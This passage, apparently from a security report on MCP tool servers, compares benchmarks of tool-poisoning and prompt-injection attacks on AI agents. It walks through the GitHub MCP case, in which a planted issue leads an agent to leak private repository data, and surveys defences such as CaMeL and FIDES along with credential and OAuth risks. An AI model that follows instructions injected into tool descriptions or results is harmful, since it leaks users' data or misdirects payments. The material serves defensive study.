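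The benchmark covered 20 model configurations. The attacks succeeded 36.5 per cent of the time on average, ranging from 5.1 per cent for Qwen3-14b with its reasoning mode off to 72.8 per cent for o1-mini. The models almost never refused, and the highest refusal rate, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's, was below 3 per cent. When an attack failed, it was usually because the model had ignored the instruction. In 18.9 per cent of the failures, the model called the poisoned tool itself. The benchmark counts this as a failed attack because it isn't stealthy, but running an attacker's tool could still do a lot of harm.

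The most successful attacks changed a value in a tool call that the user wanted anyway. These worked 46.7 per cent of the time, while attacks that induced an unrelated action worked 26.7 or 36.7 per cent, depending on how the user's request triggered them. The company paying invoices is vulnerable to the first kind because the employee expects a payment, so a changed account number is the only sign that something is wrong.

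More capable models were often easier to attack, which Wang and colleagues attribute to the models' skill at following instructions. With Qwen3-8b, turning on reasoning raised the attack success rate from 14.0 to 41.8 per cent. The benchmark recorded the calls that models chose but didn't carry them out, so it can't show how many would have caused damage.

Yang, Gao and colleagues (2025) tested complete hosts in *MCPSecBench*. The February 2026 version covers Claude Desktop with Claude Opus 4.5, an OpenAI agent with GPT-4.1, and Cursor. They ran each of 17 kinds of attack 15 times. Tool poisoning succeeded every time on all three hosts, with no refusals. Change after approval succeeded in 93 per cent of runs on Claude Desktop and Cursor and in 73 per cent on the OpenAI agent.

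Instructions in tool results seemed less effective, with success rates of 33 per cent on Claude Desktop, 27 per cent on Cursor and zero on the OpenAI agent. The zero is no evidence of resistance, because the OpenAI agent never refused these attacks. The benchmark classes all 15 runs as technical failures, such as a missing file. The rates of 100 per cent show that an attack works reliably over 15 repetitions under the researchers' conditions, but they are little evidence of how many different attacks would work.

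Yang and colleagues also added two protective systems to the hosts. One stopped only 4.4 per cent of the tool-poisoning attempts, and the other doesn't cover that attack.

### Tests on newer models

In July 2026, Shaikh and Montaruli tested 18 models through eleven frameworks and through OpenAI's interface without a framework. Each test connected an agent to a malicious server and to an honest one that offered five tools for files and web requests. The researchers placed a secret in a shared folder and checked whether it reached a web server they ran as the attacker. They planned 9,720 tests across 45 attack scenarios, and 9,215 of them produced a verdict.

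The attacks succeeded in 2,113 cases, or 22.9 per cent. The secret reached the attacker's web server in 255 cases, and in another 487 the agent contacted that server without sending the secret. Most of the others count as successes because the agent made a call the attacker wanted. Many of those calls went to dummy tools that never sent anything, though a real attacker would have used working ones.

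Attack success rates varied widely between models. Attacks succeeded in 49.7 per cent of tests on Amazon's Nova Pro, 12.4 per cent on GPT-5.5, 1.5 per cent (8 of 530) on Claude Opus 4.8, and 2 of 465 tests on Claude Fable 5. Opus 4.8 also explicitly refused in 223 tests, about 42 per cent, citing the poisoned description. A year earlier, no model in Wang and colleagues' benchmark had a refusal rate as high as 3 per cent. The two studies used different attacks, but a gap this large suggests that some models have learned to recognise tool poisoning.

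Models don't always resist attacks they recognise. Ten attacks succeeded against Claude Sonnet 5, and in four of them its output identified the prompt injection before it made the harmful call. Newer models aren't always safer, since the attack success rate rose from 21.6 per cent for Mistral Large 2 to 43.7 per cent for Mistral Large 3.

The choice of framework mattered much less than the choice of model. The pooled rates for OpenAI's plain interface and eight of the frameworks were between 23.4 and 26.1 per cent. Pydantic AI did better, at 16.6 per cent, because it refuses to register two tools with the same name, which happened to block some of the attacks. None of the frameworks had a defence designed for tool poisoning.

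*COPEX* (Birhan, Rostamzadeh and colleagues, 2026) reports less reassuring results. The study tested nine models in the same agent software on 25 kinds of attack, with 15 runs of each. The overall success rate was 64.4 per cent, but this includes attacks on the network and the client that a model can't see or prevent. The study's "tool poisoning" category covers fabricated results from security checks, and poisoned descriptions appear under two other names. Descriptions that induce an unnecessary extra call worked 51.9 per cent of the time, and those that alter the values in the user's own request worked 43.0 per cent.

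Claude Opus 4.7 made the extra call in 40 per cent of runs but never altered the user's values. GPT-5.5 made the call in 80 per cent of runs and altered the values in 67 per cent. Gemini 3.1 made the call in 80 per cent and altered the values in every run. Change-after-approval attacks succeeded in 56.3 per cent of runs on average, but never against the two Claude models.

The researchers then had another model scan the user's request, every tool definition and every result. Across eight kinds of attack and four models, this cut the attacks' success rate from 80.6 to 41.2 per cent. It hardly helped against poisoned descriptions. The extra-call attack still worked in 80 per cent of runs on Gemini 3.1 and Grok 4.3, the same as before, and only GPT-5.5 improved. The samples are small, at five runs each. The scanner also read each definition only once, when the server registered it, so it would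 have missed any later change.

Better models may help only against attacks that depend on persuasive wording. *WebMCP Tool Surface Poisoning* (2026), which studies a variant of the protocol for web browsers, compared GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet with the newer GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. The success rates of several wording-based attacks were 13 to 18 percentage points lower with the newer models. In two conditions where the malicious tool only had to be present, the newer models still called it 94 and 100 per cent of the time.

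| Study | Models or hosts | Attacks with poisoned descriptions | Lowest and highest success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | 20 model configurations | 1,348 cases on 45 servers | 5.1% to 72.8% |
| Yang and colleagues | 3 hosts | One kind, 15 runs per host | 100% on all three |
| Shaikh and Montaruli | 18 models | 45 scenarios, some using other routes | 0.4% to 49.7% |
| Birhan and colleagues | 9 models | Extra call, 15 runs per model | 0% to 80% |
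| Birhan and colleagues | The same 9 models | Altered values, 15 runs per model | 0% to 100% |

### From the laboratory to deployed hosts

Benchmark results vary widely even for the same model. Attacks on DeepSeek-R1 succeeded 70.9 per cent of the time in Wang and colleagues' tests and 3.6 per cent in Shaikh and Montaruli's. The attacks were different, and the later study required an agent to make the call rather than just propose it. Shaikh and Montaruli also didn't measure how well each model did its tasks without an attack, so a model that is bad at using tools could look safe. A company can compare models within one study, but it shouldn't read any of these rates as the chance that its own agent will be compromised.

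All the tests of poisoned descriptions start with a malicious server already connected. As Birhan and colleagues acknowledge, the attack success rates measure how susceptible a model is once an attack reaches it. The danger in practice also depends on how common such attacks are, how easily an attacker gets access and what the attack costs.

A deployed host may be safer than a test program, because it can ask the user to confirm a payment or filter what the model reads. But Yang and colleagues found that tool poisoning worked on every finished product they tested, which is a reason not to rely on the host for protection. None of those products, however, ran the newest models from the July tests, such as Claude Opus 4.8.

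A deployed host may also do worse than it would in the benchmarks. The benchmarks use published techniques, and Shaikh and Montaruli note that models may have seen similar attacks during training. A real attacker can write new ones and keep adjusting them for a particular model. When the researchers repeated the whole experiment, 93.5 per cent of the tests ended the same way. Claude Opus 4.8's rate of 1.5 per cent could therefore mean that a few attacks work often and nearly all the others fail every time, rather than that any given attack works about once in 67 attempts. An attacker who found one of the few that work often could use it against every company with the same model and a similar set-up.

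### Whether a malicious library could do the same

People who hold the dependency view have a good objection, which is that a malicious library inside the host could also tamper with the model's input. It could rewrite a tool definition before the model reads it, or add a sentence to an invoice. It could also bypass the model and change the account number in the finished call, or steal one of the host's credentials. Such code would work nearly every time, while a poisoned description often fails, and almost always fails against the most resistant models.

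Proponents of this view argue that an attacker who uses a library has to get code installed on the company's machine, where the company can scan it, pin its version and restrict what it can reach. A remote vendor can attack just by returning text to the agent, and a supplier can do so by sending an invoice. A scanner that looks for dangerous code finds nothing in either, and the company's own agent then makes the payment through an authorised call.

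Shaikh and Montaruli reported their findings to four organisations, two of which answered that their software treats connected servers as trusted. Microsoft replied that "the attacker must already control the MCP server". Deepset, the company behind the Haystack framework, expects users to vet a third-party server as they would any other outside service.

Vetting a vendor is reasonable, but it assumes that the company can trust the vendor for one purpose only. That is true of an ordinary web service, because the company's own program determines whom to pay. If the company connects the same service to an agent, the vendor can also write text that influences payments, which the company never meant to entrust to it. Vetting the vendor also doesn't protect against an instruction from a supplier.

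A local server is the clearest case of a larger exposure, because it can usually open the same files as a library and also supplies text to the model. A remote server avoids the risk of third-party code on the company's machine but adds the risk that its text will mislead the model. If the document server is the agent's only tool, a poisoned description can't do much more than the vendor could already do with the invoices it receives. If the agent can also make payments, the same description can cost the company money.

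## The view that the danger lies in which tools are combined

A company usually reviews tool servers one at a time. It might approve the accounting server in January and the document server in March, after checking each vendor's code and reputation. On the third view, the most important issue is what the agent can do with both servers, which these reviews don't cover. No server is safe or dangerous in itself, because a tool that is harmless alongside one set of tools may be dangerous alongside another. The risk depends on the whole session, meaning everything the model reads and every tool it can call during a task.

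The maintainers of the Model Context Protocol took this position in a March 2026 blog post, calling risk "a property of the session, not of any single server". They give the example of a tool that searches email. Whether it is dangerous depends on what other tools the agent has, so it can't be judged from its own description.

### Three conditions for data theft

Willison (2025) argues in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* that an agent is open to data theft when three conditions hold at once: it can access private data, it reads content that an attacker could have written, and it can send information somewhere the attacker can see it. The attacker can use that content to instruct the model what to look for and where to send it. The model can then use its access to find the data and the outgoing channel to deliver it.

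The theft fails if the agent has only two of these capabilities. If an agent can search an employee's email but can't send anything, a stranger can email the employee a hostile instruction, and the model may then give the employee a wrong answer, but the stranger receives nothing. An agent that reads public web pages and posts on a public forum might post nonsense on an attacker's orders, but it has no secrets to reveal. An agent that reads company files and sends email, but never reads anything from outside, could still send a file to the wrong person by mistake, but an attacker has no way to instruct it to do so.

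It's easy to underestimate how many of the three conditions a tool meets. Willison points out that a tool can leak data by requesting a web address, because the address can contain the data. The request can come from loading an image or from the user clicking a link. A single email tool that reads and sends messages can meet all three conditions.

### How MCP makes the combination easier

The protocol's maintainers say that MCP lets users easily assemble dangerous combinations of tools, and that users routinely do so, but they don't claim that MCP created this risk. Their post describes a demonstration that combined a hostile calendar event, a calendar server and a tool for running code on the user's machine. The code tool was essential, and the attack would have worked equally well if that tool had been built into the host.

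Users may not notice that they have combined tools in a dangerous way. *Securing the Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2025) describes a product manager who connects an agent to the company's data warehouse, two project trackers, email and the customer support system. Each connection has an ordinary purpose, but together they let an instruction in a customer's support ticket reach the data in all the other systems.

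*Parasites in the Toolchain* (Zhao, Hou and colleagues, 2025) examines how many tools could be used in such an attack. In its example, a user asks for recent social media posts about a conference, and one of the posts contains instructions. The model uses a file tool to read a configuration file that holds secret keys, then an email tool to send the file out. All three tools work as intended. The attacker needs the combination because the tool that fetches posts can't open the user's files, whatever the post says.

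Zhao and colleagues examined 12,230 tools on 1,360 servers and found 1,062 tools that could serve in an attack of this kind, spread over 370 servers (27 per cent). These figures don't measure how many users have connected a dangerous combination of tools.

An ordinary mail program also meets the three conditions, but it doesn't follow instructions in the messages. The third view therefore builds on the second and adds that the harm depends on which actions the model can take.

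### The GitHub case

The best-known example is Invariant Labs' *GitHub MCP Exploited* (2025). GitHub keeps each project in its own repository, which can be public or private, and publishes an official tool server that lets an agent read and change a user's repositories. The researchers didn't tamper with this server.

The researchers set up a GitHub account with several private repositories and a public one containing a simple Pac-Man game. Anyone can open an issue on a public repository, usually to report a bug. Acting as the attacker, the researchers opened an issue containing instructions for an AI agent. Then, acting as the owner, they asked Claude Desktop, running Claude 4 Opus, to look at the public repository's open issues.

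The agent read the hostile issue and followed its instructions. It copied information from the private repositories into a pull request (a proposed change to the code) on the public repository, where anyone could read it. The information included the name of a private project, the owner's plan to move to South America and the owner's salary.

By default, Claude Desktop asks the user to confirm each tool call, so an attentive owner could have stopped the attack. Invariant Labs says many users choose "Always Allow" instead. DevClass' *Researchers warn of prompt injection vulnerability in GitHub MCP* describes this as the researchers' suspicion, and neither account gives a figure.

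Vetting the server would not have prevented the theft, because a reviewer would have found code that correctly returns issues and opens pull requests on request. heise online's *Attack via GitHub MCP server* confirms that the demonstration used no bug in the server, and explains that the agent could see the private repositories because it worked through the user's own account. Invariant Labs concludes that GitHub can't fix the problem by changing the server alone.

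The case also shows that the third view is too strong in its simplest form. Willison notes that GitHub's server met all three conditions by itself, so a company that connected only this server, from a reputable publisher, would still have been exposed. It therefore makes more sense to count capabilities than servers. A reviewer who checked the server against the three conditions would have seen the danger without finding any flaw in the code.

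Invariant Labs proposes a rule that an agent may access only one repository per session. A program checks each call and blocks it if it names a different repository from earlier calls. After reading the public issue, the agent could no longer open a private repository. The rule would also block legitimate work, such as copying a fix from one repository to another. As with the WhatsApp demonstration, Invariant Labs gives no success rate and is advertising its own software, but the rule is simple enough that a company could write its own version.

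### The three conditions in the invoice example

The agent that pays suppliers also meets all three conditions, although neither of its servers was designed to leak anything.

| | Private data | Text from outsiders | Way to send data out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Document server | Invoices from every supplier | Anything a supplier prints on an invoice, and anything the vendor adds | Each call reaches the vendor, but not the suppliers |
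| Accounting server | Supplier records | Little, unless suppliers write some of the records | Payments, if they include a reference that the recipient can read |

A supplier who wants to know what a competitor charges could put an instruction on an invoice. The model would open the competitor's invoice and copy the price into the reference of its next payment to the supplier, who would read it on a bank statement. This is a slow way to steal data, but one price may be all the supplier wants.

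The company can prevent the leak by removing any one of the conditions. If each session can open only one supplier's invoices and can't look up other suppliers, the model has no competitor's price to copy. If the accounting server generates payment references itself, the model can't choose what they contain. An employee could instead type in the amounts and due dates so that the model never reads a supplier's text, but that would remove most of the reason for having the agent.

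These measures do not necessarily protect the company's money. If the company removes the private data but lets the model copy account numbers from invoices, an instruction from a supplier can still send a payment to the wrong account. That attack needs only text from an outsider and a tool that makes payments. Willison's conditions are a test for data theft, so a company also has to check whether outsiders' text can influence an action that would be hard to undo.

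### Tracking where data came from

The host can restrict a tool according to what the model has already read, instead of removing it. The maintainers' post quotes a reader of Willison's newsletter who proposed treating a session as tainted once it contains untrusted content. From then on, the host would block any action that could send data out, or ask a person to approve it. In the invoice example, the first invoice would taint the session, so the employee would have to approve every payment.

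A finer method is to label each piece of data. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes FIDES, a Microsoft system that gives data an integrity label, which records whether it is trusted, and a confidentiality label, which records who may read it. Anything the model produces from several pieces of data takes the most restrictive combination of their labels, so it is untrusted if any source is untrusted. If Anna, Ben and Carla may read one document and Ben, Carla and David may read another, only Ben and Carla may read a summary of both.

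The host then checks the labels before each call. A rule for payments can require that no untrusted text influenced the decision to pay. A rule for messages can require that every recipient is allowed to read the contents. In the GitHub case, the messages rule would have stopped the pull request, because it would have shown everyone information that only the owner was allowed to read.

These rules don't depend on the model recognising an attack, which is useful because a model's resistance can weaken when an attacker keeps trying. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) cites tests in which attacks on Claude Opus 4.5 in coding environments succeeded 4.7 per cent of the time with one attempt, 33.6 per cent with ten and 63.0 per cent with a hundred.

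### How CaMeL works

CaMeL, a system that Google DeepMind introduced in 2025, goes further and prevents the model that plans the work from reading untrusted text at all. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, describe its design, which would work like this for the invoices:

1. A planning model reads the employee's request and the list of tools, but no invoices. It writes a short program that opens each invoice, extracts the supplier's name, the amount and the due date, looks up the supplier's account number, and pays if the invoice falls due this week.
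2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs this program and makes the tool calls.
3. When `read_invoice` returns an invoice, the interpreter stores it under labels that record where it came from and who may read it. The planning model doesn't see it.
4. A quarantined model, which has no tools, reads the invoice and fills in the requested fields. The interpreter stores these values with labels too.
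5. Before each call, the interpreter runs a policy, a small function that examines the tool, the inputs and their labels, and then allows or refuses the call.

An instruction printed on an invoice reaches only the quarantined model. That model can't call a tool or change the program, so the instruction can't make the agent open a competitor's invoice. The instruction can still make the quarantined model return a false value. Willison proposed separating the two models in 2023, and CaMeL adds the labels to handle the false values that separation alone lets through. If the company's policy requires account numbers to come from its own supplier records, the interpreter blocks payment to an account number taken from an invoice.

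The supplier's name on the invoice determines which record the program looks up, so a very strict policy would also mark the account number in that record as untrusted. The company would probably accept the account number anyway, since the money could only go to a supplier it already knows. The amount has to come from the invoice, and CaMeL can't verify that 4,200 euros is the right price, so the company still needs a spending limit or a check against its orders.

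A sandbox couldn't make these distinctions. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) gives the example of a sandbox that lets an agent send email. An attacker can then get data out in a plausible-looking email, because the sandbox checks only whether the agent may send email, not where the contents came from.

### Security and task completion

Researchers usually test these systems on AgentDojo, a benchmark of 97 tasks in banking, messaging, travel and office work. Narisetty and colleagues report that CaMeL completed 77 per cent of the tasks under attack, compared with 84 per cent for an undefended agent, and that none of the attacks it was designed to stop succeeded. CaMeL used about 2.8 times as much input text and 2.7 times as much output text, which makes each task more expensive.

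FIDES also stopped every attack in AgentDojo when Costa and colleagues turned on its policies. Attacks succeeded with the policies off, so the labels don't stop attacks unless someone writes rules that use them. With the policies on and GPT-4o as the model, FIDES completed 8 per cent more tasks than a simple agent under the same restrictions.

Narisetty and colleagues warn against relying on such results, because the benchmark's attacks are fixed and researchers chose them before the defences existed. Twelve earlier defences did badly when other researchers designed attacks specifically against them. Most failed more than 90 per cent of the time, although researchers had previously reported almost no successful attacks against most of them. Those defences generally tried to make a model recognise or ignore hostile text, whereas CaMeL enforces fixed rules, so it may resist such attacks better.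 But its developers have shown that information can still leak indirectly, for example through which steps a program takes.

Newer evidence is limited. Narisetty and colleagues tested Progent, which checks each tool call against a list of permissions, on a small open model. Progent reduced the success rate of the standard attacks from 25.8 to 4.2 per cent, and an attack designed to defeat Progent succeeded 2.6 per cent of the time. *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026), a larger comparison of ten defences, found CaMeL the most effective overall, but CaMeL also reduced the completion of ordinary tasks the most on four of the five models.

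CaMeL checks a call only when the program reaches it, so a long task can fail at the last step. To reduce this waste, Nikolaou and colleagues extend it with CaMeLoT, which examines the whole program before it runs. CaMeLoT can require, for example, that the agent look up a supplier before paying it, whichever path the program takes. If the program could break the rule, CaMeLoT shows the planning model how, and the model tries again. The check sometimes rejects safe programs, because it treats a loop as if it could stop after any number of rounds.

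### The objection that useful agents need all three conditions

Many people want agents for work that meets Willison's conditions. Bowley, in *Does the “lethal trifecta” kill the idea of fully autonomous AI Agents*, lists invoices among the private data an agent might see and supplier documents among the untrusted text it might read. An agent would have to see both together to pay a bill. Willison advises people who connect tools themselves to avoid the combination. If that is the only safe course, companies would lose much of what they hope to gain from agents.

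CaMeL doesn't fully answer this, because it has to write its program before it has read anything. That is often possible. Li, Wen and colleagues (2026) note in *AgentDyn* that an agent asked to pay a named bill can plan in advance to read the file and then send the money. In other tasks, the next step depends on what the agent finds, such as a shopping site that requires it to log in first. Only 6 of AgentDojo's 97 tasks are of this second kind, so the benchmark favours agents that keep to their first plan.

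Li and colleagues built a benchmark of 60 tasks that require the agent to change its plan and follow a helpful instruction from outside. On the four models in their main results, CaMeL let no attacks through and completed no tasks. Without a defence, GPT-4o completed 53 per cent of the tasks and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 60 per cent. DRIFT, a system that can revise its plan, completed 30 to 37 per cent on the three commercial models and let through 0.8 to 3.1 per cent of attacks.

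The zero is a serious result, but CaMeL may still be useful in practice. Li and colleagues deliberately chose tasks that a fixed plan can't complete, while a company's own work would also include tasks that it can. They also told the agents never to ask the user for confirmation, which ruled out the obvious way to continue after a policy refuses a call.

In *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026) reply to the objection by arguing that agents with labels should be compared with the agents companies already use, which ask a person before every consequential action. An agent with labels needs to ask only when a call would break the policy. Their system, PRUDENTIA, extends FIDES by telling the model the policies so that it can look for a plan that complies.

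With OpenAI's o3-mini, a simple agent that asked before every consequential action needed 48.2 approvals on average over five runs for the AgentDojo tasks it completed. Adding labels to that agent reduced the number to 32.4, and FIDES needed 18.8 for the tasks it completed. PRUDENTIA completed 59.1 per cent of the tasks without any approvals, compared with 50.1 per cent for FIDES and 24.3 per cent for the simple agent. With o4-mini, PRUDENTIA needed about half as many approvals as FIDES but completed slightly fewer tasks, 73.2 per cent against 75.7.

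PRUDENTIA can also ask the user to approve a piece of text instead of each action. If a trusted colleague emails a list of ten jobs, the user can approve the email once and let the agent do all ten. This saves effort, but everything in the email then counts as trusted, including any sentence the user overlooked. Kolluri and colleagues assume that people reject harmful requests, so their claim that no attack succeeds depends partly on users doing so.

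A company can also divide the work between two agents. One agent reads the invoices and fills in a table, but has no access to payments. An ordinary program checks the table against the company's orders, and a second agent pays the invoices listed in it. The table should contain only fields with a strict format, such as dates and amounts, because a free-text column could carry a supplier's instruction to the second agent. This arrangement is cruder than CaMeL, but it works with existing hosts. According to Narisetty and colleagues, CaMeL requires developers to rebuild the agent.

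### What these systems assume about tool servers

CaMeL, FIDES and PRUDENTIA all trust the tools. They protect against hostile text in the data that a tool returns, and Kolluri and colleagues explicitly exclude tool poisoning. This is a large exception for a company that uses third-party servers. CaMeL's planning model never reads an invoice, but it does read the document vendor's description of `read_invoice`, so a false rule that the vendor adds there can influence the plan before any label applies.

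Labels can also be wrong from the start. Narisetty and colleagues point out that these systems treat whatever the user enters as trusted, even text pasted from a stranger's email. In FIDES, data that a developer forgets to label counts as trusted by default.

So a company that adopts one of these systems still has to review each server's tool definitions and stop when their hashes change. It should also label everything from an outside vendor as untrusted unless it has a reason not to. The document vendor could then still return a false amount, but it would have much less influence over where the money goes.

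## How much authority a tool server receives

Most tool servers need access to an account to be useful, so connecting one usually means giving it a credential. The three views differ on how much authority the server then has. On the dependency view, it has the authority its own credential gives it. On the other two, it also has some of the authority of the other servers in the session, because its text can influence the calls the agent makes to them.

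A tool server often has fewer permissions than a library, which shares all the permissions of the program that loads it. A credential for a tool server can be limited to one folder or to read-only access, and managing such credentials is familiar work. Dhamsania (2026), in *MCP has tightened its authentication rules four times*, discusses a list of ten MCP risks from OWASP, a non-profit that publishes such lists for many kinds of software. Two of the ten concern text that an agent reads and acts on, and the other eight concern infrastructure, including credentials, scope and identity. This count doesn't show which risks cause the most harm, but it suggests that much of the work is ordinary security.

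Custody of credentials makes tool servers look worse in comparison with software libraries. A malicious library has to steal a credential, whereas a remote server receives one in normal operation and keeps it on machines the company can't inspect. That credential may still work after the company disconnects the server.

A server can get its authority from a long-lived key, a token issued through OAuth, or a token that it passes on to another service.

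| | Who can read it | What it permits | When it ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long-lived key | The server, the libraries inside it, and often any program that can open the user's files | Often everything its owner can do | When someone cancels or replaces it |
| OAuth token | The host and the server | The scopes the user approved | When it expires, unless someone renews it |
| Token passed on | The host, the server and each service that receives it | Whatever each of those services accepts it for | When it expires or the issuer cancels it |

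### Long-lived keys

An API key is a string that a program presents to a service instead of a username and password. A personal access token works similarly but carries a particular user's permissions. Either may last for years, and the service will accept it from anyone who has a copy.

The user of a local server typically pastes the key into the host's configuration file. When the host starts the server, it passes the key on as an environment variable, one of the server's start-up settings. *Insecure credential storage plagues MCP*, by the security company Trail of Bits, reports that Claude Desktop's configuration file on macOS had permissions that let every user and program on the machine read it. An attacker could therefore get the keys through ordinary malware, a flaw in an unrelated program that reads files, or a badly configured cloud backup.

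Some users instead type a key into the chat for the model to pass to the server. The key then becomes part of the conversation, and Trail of Bits found that the code editors Cursor and Windsurf kept conversation logs that anyone on the machine could read. A community-built server for the design tool Figma accepted the user's token this way, through a tool call, and then saved it in a file that other users could read and, under some settings, change. An attacker who could change the file could replace the token with their own, and the user would then unknowingly save confidential designs in the attacker's account.

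Trail of Bits calls the practice widespread, but it gives examples and no count. Open file permissions are easy to correct. The key's exposure to other code is harder to fix, because the server must be able to read its own key, and every library it loads can read it too.

Help Net Security's *Your pinned MCP server may not be as pinned as you think* (2026) reports a case from the lab of Corelight, a network security company. An administrator had configured a server to run one fixed release, but over five weeks it ran with 15 different sets of dependencies, because the program that launched it fetched the libraries again whenever it rebuilt the server's environment. Of the server's 69 packages, 23 changed version, including the cryptography package. In one week, that workstation's servers contacted 11 systems used to manage the network over 1,600 times. One of these systems was the firewall,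 and code in any of the packages would have run with the same access.

Corelight then reviewed 35 servers and found a similar fault in the recommended installation of 23 of them. Its remedy was to install each server once from a list of exact versions and hashes. Five servers installed this way started 457 times in two weeks without any change. The case shows that a local tool server still carries the risk of third-party libraries, because it contains dozens of them and gives them its credentials.

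The owner of an access token decides how much it permits. Pluto Security's *How We Made a GitLab MCP Server Hand Us Its Own Access* describes flaws in a tool server for GitLab, a code-hosting site, that let an attacker obtain the personal access token stored in the server's environment. The token gave the attacker the owner's access to every repository, stored secret and administrative function. The attack needed no prompt injection. If the owner had limited the token to reading one repository, the attacker could have read only that repository.

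Trend Micro's *Beware of MCP Hardcoded Credentials* distinguishes between a credential set on the server and one that the client supplies. If the credential is set on the server, everyone who can call the server may be using the same one, whatever their own permissions are. Trend Micro considers it safest, in theory, for the client to supply the credential, preferably an OAuth token that it keeps in a vault, a program for storing secrets.

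### How OAuth works

OAuth lets a user give a program limited access to an account without giving it the password. A separate login service, called the authorisation server, asks the user what to allow and then issues an access token. Zuplo's *OAuth 2.1 authentication for MCP servers* sets out the exchange under the July 2026 specification, which in outline runs as follows:

1. The host's client sends the tool server a request without a token. The server refuses it and tells the client where to find the authorisation server.
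2. The client creates a one-time secret, the proof key, and opens the user's browser at the authorisation server. It sends a value computed from the proof key but keeps the key itself.
3. The user logs in, sees what the client is asking for, and approves it. The authorisation server sends a short code back through the browser.
4. The client exchanges the code and the proof key for an access token. Someone who intercepted only the code could not complete this step.
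5. The client includes the token in its requests, and the tool server checks that the token was meant for it.

An access token's scope is the list of things it permits, and its audience is the server that is supposed to accept it. After the token expires, the client must get a new one. Many authorisation servers also issue a refresh token, which a program can exchange for new access tokens without involving the user again.

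The company can also end the access early by cancelling the token at the authorisation server. This works wherever the copies are, provided that the service receiving the token asks the authorisation server whether it is still valid. Some services check only the token's signature and expiry time, and will accept a cancelled token until it expires. Dhamsania warns against servers that load credentials at start-up and keep them, but overstates the problem by saying that nobody can meaningfully revoke a token in a program's memory.

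If the tool server belongs to the service that holds the data, one token is enough. Often it belongs to a third party and acts as a go-between. Obsidian Security's *When MCP Meets OAuth* describes how the client then gets a token for the tool server, while the tool server gets its own token for the service behind it. The user sees one login, but the tool server keeps the second token, which is the more valuable one.

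### Passing a token on

A developer can avoid the second layer by having the tool server forward the client's token to the service behind it. The Model Context Protocol's *Security best practices* (2025) calls this "token passthrough" and classes it as an anti-pattern, a common solution that developers should avoid. Such a tool server accepts a token without checking that the authorisation server issued the token for it.

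Suppose the company's document server and customer database accept the same token. The document server's vendor needs the token to serve the company's requests, but can also use it to send requests to the customer database. Because the token is valid, the database treats those requests as coming from the company's agent, and its log will probably name the agent as the sender.

A token can name its audience, the service it is meant for, to prevent a vendor from using it elsewhere. If the token's audience is the document server, the database rejects it, and the vendor gains no new access. Every service has to check the audience, because one that doesn't will accept tokens meant for others.

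### The confused deputy

Even if each server's credential covers only what that server needs, a dishonest server may be able to use another server's authority through the agent. The agent is then a confused deputy, a program induced to use its legitimate authority on behalf of someone who lacks that authority.

The Australian Cyber Security Centre's guidance, written with the other Five Eyes agencies, illustrates this with an invented procurement department whose agent approves purchases and writes to vendors. For convenience, the department gives the agent broad access to the financial systems, email and contracts, and reviews those permissions only at installation. Other agents come to rely on its output. An attacker then compromises a minor tool in the procurement agent's workflow that nobody considered risky, and uses it to send the agent carefully written requests. The agent changes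 contracts and approves payments without triggering an alert.

The logs look legitimate because they accurately record that the procurement agent approved a payment with its own credentials and within its permissions. They don't show whose text led the model to approve it. Monitoring software that looks for unauthorised accounts or failed logins would miss the problem too, since there aren't any. An investigator would need a record of everything the model had read before the approval.

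The agencies recommend giving each agent its own identity and the fewest permissions its tasks require. A separate identity lets the company tell the agent's payments from an employee's, but not the payments it wanted from those an attacker caused, so the limit on permissions provides most of the protection. In the scenario, an agent that could draft payments but not approve them would have been much less useful to the attacker.

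A tool server can do more than its own credential allows, because it can trick the agent into using the agent's authority on its behalf. This is known as the confused deputy problem. A library doesn't need to trick the program that loads it, since it can use that program's authority directly.

### Consent given to a go-between

The confused deputy problem also occurs in OAuth without any language model. It affects tool servers that act as go-betweens and use a single identity with the service behind them for all their users' clients. The Model Context Protocol documentation describes the problem in two stages. In the first, a user connects a legitimate client and gives the service consent. The service then stores a cookie in the user's browser so it won't request consent again for the same go-between.

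In the second stage, an attacker connects their own client to the go-between and gets the user to follow a link. The service recognises the go-between and finds the cookie from when the user approved a different client, so it skips the consent page. The go-between receives access to the user's account and passes it to the attacker's client. Obsidian notes that not all services remember consent this way, so not every go-between is exposed.

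The go-between can fix this by asking for the user's consent itself, separately for each client, before it sends the user on. According to Cloudflare's *Securing MCP servers*, the consent page must show the client's name, the scopes it requests and the address that will receive the tokens, and other websites must not be able to forge or embed the page. A customer who trusts a go-between is therefore also trusting its developer to have built this page correctly, and is unlikely to check.

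### How servers handle credentials in practice

The most quoted survey, *State of MCP Server Security 2025* (Skverer, 2025), comes from Astrix, a company that sells software for managing the credentials programs use. The survey collected 5,205 GitHub repositories that appeared to contain tool servers. It used a language model to classify the credentials mentioned in each repository's README, the introductory page with installation instructions.

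About 88 per cent of the servers required credentials. About 53 per cent of all servers used static credentials (API keys or personal access tokens), 8.5 per cent used OAuth, and the model could not identify the credential type for another 26.4 per cent.

The figures are approximate. About 30 per cent of the repositories were not real servers, so the percentages are probably based on fewer than 4,000 servers. Skverer says the model's judgement of whether a server needs credentials at all is probably unreliable. A README may also mention only the simplest way to connect. The survey dates from October 2025, before the latest revision of the protocol's authorisation rules.

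It also found that 79 per cent of API keys reach the server through environment variables. This follows the specification for local servers, although Skverer presents it as a weakness. Astrix's remedy, a free program that fetches the key from a vault when the server starts, also puts the key in an environment variable. The program usefully keeps keys out of configuration files, but Skverer acknowledges that it does not reduce what a key permits or shorten its life. The server's libraries can also still read the key.

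The evidence on servers that anyone can call is weaker. thevibeish's *518 MCP Servers Scanned*, an anonymous report from April 2026 or earlier, found no authentication on 214 servers, or 41 per cent. Of these, 156 offered tools that anyone could call. The figure of 214 overstates the danger because some servers show their list of tools to everyone but require a credential to run them, and others, such as a server for public weather data, have little to protect. The serious cases are servers that hold a powerful credential of their own and accept calls from strangers, who can then use that credential without seeing it.

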